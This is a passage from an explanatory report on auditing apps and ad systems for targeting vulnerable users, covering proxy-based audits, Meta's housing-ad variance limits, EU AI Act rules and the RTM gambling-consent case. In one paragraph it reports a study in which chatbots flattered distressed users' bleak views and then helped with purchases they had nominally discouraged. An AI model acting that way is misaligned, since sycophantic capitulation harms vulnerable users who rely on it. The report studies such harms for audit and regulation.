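Researchers have used this approach, supplying a trait through proxies, to audit how systems respond to users' identities and opinions rather than their vulnerabilities. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* distinguishes audits that state a user's identity from audits that vary only the cues associated with it. On social media, auditors use "sock puppets", artificial accounts whose behavior they control. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes earlier audits that gave such accounts a political leaning only through the accounts they followed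 or the videos they watched.

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) covers a vulnerability close to the one in the example. In 900 sessions with three commercial chatbots, a distressed user asked for help choosing a luxury product. The chatbots sometimes agreed that the world is unkind and status matters, then gave detailed help with a purchase they had nominally discouraged. The study examined how chatbots balance protecting a user with answering the question. It did not test how a sales goal changes their behavior.

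A proxies-only test of the shopping app could combine these designs. The auditor would create pairs of accounts with the same purchases and total screen time. One account in each pair would be active after 2 a.m. and have stopped commuting, while the other would be active in the evening and still commute. Neither would mention health. Further accounts could imitate night-shift workers, who are also active after 2 a.m. but still travel to work. If the app showed the offer to the accounts that had stopped commuting but not to the night-shift accounts, it would be responding to more than the time of night.

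An outside auditor could not switch off the app's sales goal, so the full test would need the operator's cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand it. Artificial accounts would also miss any proxy their designers did not suspect, as would the synthetic users that Strümke and colleagues suggest.

The operator could randomly assign volunteers who had completed a depression questionnaire to the two versions of the app. This test would include all the volunteers' real proxies, even ones nobody had thought of. With 100 volunteers in each of the four groups, chance would typically shift the result by about 8 points, so an effect of 35 points would be clear. Detecting an effect as small as the 6.7 points for distress would take roughly a thousand people per group.

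### Meta's limit on who sees an ad

A regulator can also limit the demographic skew in who sees an ad. Facebook's Special Ad Audiences deleted sensitive fields, but much of the skew remained. In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice that limits how far the audience for a housing ad may differ from the people eligible to see it. The limit applies even when the advertiser did not choose a skewed audience. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) cites research finding that many problematic ads on Facebook use no advertiser targeting and reach people through the platform's own delivery software.

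Meta's Variance Reduction System enforces the limit. For each ad, the variance is

*V* = ½ Σ |*E*(*g*) − *A*(*g*)|,

where the sum runs over groups *g*. *A*(*g*) is the group's share of the ad's views, and *E*(*g*) is its share of all the ad views that eligible users received in the past 30 days. Suppose men and women each account for half of eligible users' views, but an ad's views are 40% men and 60% women. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to match.

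While an ad runs, the system measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers its bid for particular viewers. Users report their gender, but Meta estimates their race from surname and zip code. The settlement requires specified shares of housing ads to stay within each variance limit.

| Housing ads counted | Limit on variance | Share required for gender | Share required for estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
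| At least 300 views | 10% | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 views | 5% | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 views | 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| At least 1,000 views | 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as insurance, golf and university courses, spending $20 on each ad. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on.

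The system reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was usually below 5% even without it. The researchers could not obtain Meta's figures for eligible users, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system on. This assumes that the system works as intended, and may make those ads look closer to the target than they were.

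With the system on, this reduction was accompanied by a 9.8% average drop in the number of people an ad reached and a 12% rise in the cost of reaching a thousand people. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. But when the researchers instead split the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black and white men and women, they generally reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

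They also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. It also gives every ad equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If views of housing ads are similarly concentrated, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected.

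Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, apparently with looser limits. The hair product ad's audience was 43% to 44% Black when the ad was labeled as housing, 55% to 60% when it was labeled as employment or credit, and 60% to 65% with the system off.

### An outcome limit for depression

Such a limit would work well for the late-night offer if the app knew who was depressed. Assuming depressed users, who are 10% of the population, also see 10% of all ads, the night-time rule produces a variance of 21%, because they receive 31% of the offers. Targeting is profitable only if more than 25% of the recipients are depressed, a variance above 15%, so a 10% limit would remove the profit whichever proxies the app used. The app could not restore the profit by adding healthy users to disguise the targeting. To bring the 60 depressed recipients down to the 20% of the total that the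 limit allows, it would have to include 240 others, and it would lose 60 overall.

This result depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for annoying a healthy user were only 0.1, the app would show the offer to everyone, and the variance would be zero.

The larger obstacle is that nobody can estimate depression from a surname and zip code. The operator would need a detector based on behavior, and its errors would make the measured variance smaller than the true variance. With the error rates of Tieleman and colleagues' chatbot-based system, the night-time rule's variance of 21% would be measured as 12%. A rule that just met a 10% limit by this measure could have a true variance of 18% and still be profitable. With a detector as weak as the one Sehgal and colleagues built from ChatGPT histories, the night-time rule's variance would be measured as about 3.5%, which would meet even a 5% limit.

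An operator who knew a detector's error rates could use them to correct the total. A panel of volunteers could also provide the total directly, without anyone estimating other users' health. The total would be enough to check compliance, and an operator who failed the check could stop the late-night offers altogether.

Meta adjusts its bids person by person. Its software does not receive each viewer's race, but it receives a numerical summary of the viewer and learns from past data which adjustments reduce the variance. A system that adjusted offers this way to protect depressed users would probably have to learn which summaries are typical of them, and it would become another tool for finding them.

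Privacy law may also restrict such estimates. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that came into force in July 2026 extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is unclear whether that would cover estimating customers' depression to prevent exploitation.

Some lessons from housing ads would also be reversed. Reaching fewer people is a loss for an apartment ad, but not for an ad for something people regret buying. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of views, which makes sense for opportunities, but a limit on exploitation should count views. Suppose the app showed ten offers each to 10 depressed users and one each to 90 others. Counting people would give a variance of zero, because depressed users would be 10% of the people reached. Yet they would receive 100 of the 190 offers, and the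 app would earn 210.

### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the exploitation materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether or not the distortion is intended. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados, 2026) reports that a regulation published in July 2026 added two other prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from December 2.

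The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation of these conditions, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one. The guidelines define disability as a long-term impairment, including a mental one. Chronic depression might qualify, but an episode of a few weeks probably would not. The economic category can cover temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness. A user who became vulnerable after losing a job might therefore have a stronger claim than someone whose depression had no such cause.

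As an example of exploitation through a proxy, the guidelines describe a system that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postal codes who are in dire financial difficulty. A system that disproportionately affects poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, but a company does if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and does not correct it. The guidelines also exclude targeting based on broad variables such as a person's phone model or travel habits, which may reflect income without identifying people in a specific vulnerable situation.

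The shopping app falls somewhere between these examples. Nobody designed it to find depressed users, and each of its signals is as ordinary as a phone model, but together they identify people who are likely to be depressed. A matched test could be evidence that the company knew about the targeting, since it could hardly claim ignorance if it had measured an effect of 35 points.

Someone would still have to prove significant harm. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the person is, and how effects accumulate. One regretted purchase would probably not be enough, while months of debt might be. The guidelines also state that advertising is not exploitative in itself, and that a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed because of events in their private life.

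A related ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, whoever the victim is. The guidelines' examples of manipulation include an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. This example resembles the late-night offer and does not depend on a lasting disability. But the ban applies only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and that would be harder to show if the app just displayed an honest offer at 2 a.m.

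Better records could make such cases easier to prove. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that companies publish a causal graph in advance, with each path marked as permitted or forbidden, and keep a signed record of every decision. An auditor can then calculate what share of decisions would change if the protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only. In simulated loan applications with direct discrimination by gender, this share was 43%. When the published graph left out the forbidden path, the calculated share fell to 1.2%, the same as with no discrimination. A company could therefore pass the audit by publishing an incomplete graph, though a matched test would still detect the difference in treatment.

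Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, forbids online platforms to show people ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, including health data. The rule does not require proof of harm, but it applies to platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so a shop that promotes only its own goods may fall outside it. A regulator would also have to show that predicting revenue from night-time activity amounts to profiling with health data, even though the app has never labeled anyone as depressed. Behavioral audits could help establish the facts in such a case. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes them as an independent way to check whether platforms comply with the Act.

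### The problem gambler's consent

English courts have considered whether a vulnerable person's consent to marketing is valid. In the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a man known as RTM sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming, which had placed cookies on his devices, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing between 2017 and 2019. He argued that he was a gambling addict, that these activities were unlawful, and that they had caused him to gamble and lose more.

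RTM won in the High Court in January 2025. The judge accepted that RTM had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but held that his gambling condition and impaired autonomy meant he had not consented freely enough. The judge therefore concluded that all the company's activities in question had been unlawful.

The Court of Appeal overturned that decision on April 21, 2026, holding that the test for consent is objective. A company must prove that the person signified agreement through a statement or other clear action, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company does not have to prove what the person was thinking, and whether the person was vulnerable is irrelevant. The court also rejected the company's and the data protection regulator's argument that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem is relevant to whether the customer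 consented.

By this reasoning, a depressed user who accepts the shopping app's terms consents in the same way as anyone else, and even a company that had inferred the depression could rely on that consent. The decision concerned consent under data protection and electronic privacy rules, so it did not settle whether other laws allow a company to exploit such a customer. The court also held that the judge had been wrong to treat profiling for direct marketing as necessarily unlawful, and had not been entitled to find that the company used cookies to personalize its marketing to RTM. It ruled that the case must return to the High Court.

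RTM appealed again, and the UK Supreme Court granted permission in part on September 28, 2026, according to its case summary for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The issues listed there include whether consent is purely objective or has subjective elements. Unless the Supreme Court decides otherwise, a customer's vulnerability does not affect whether they consented.
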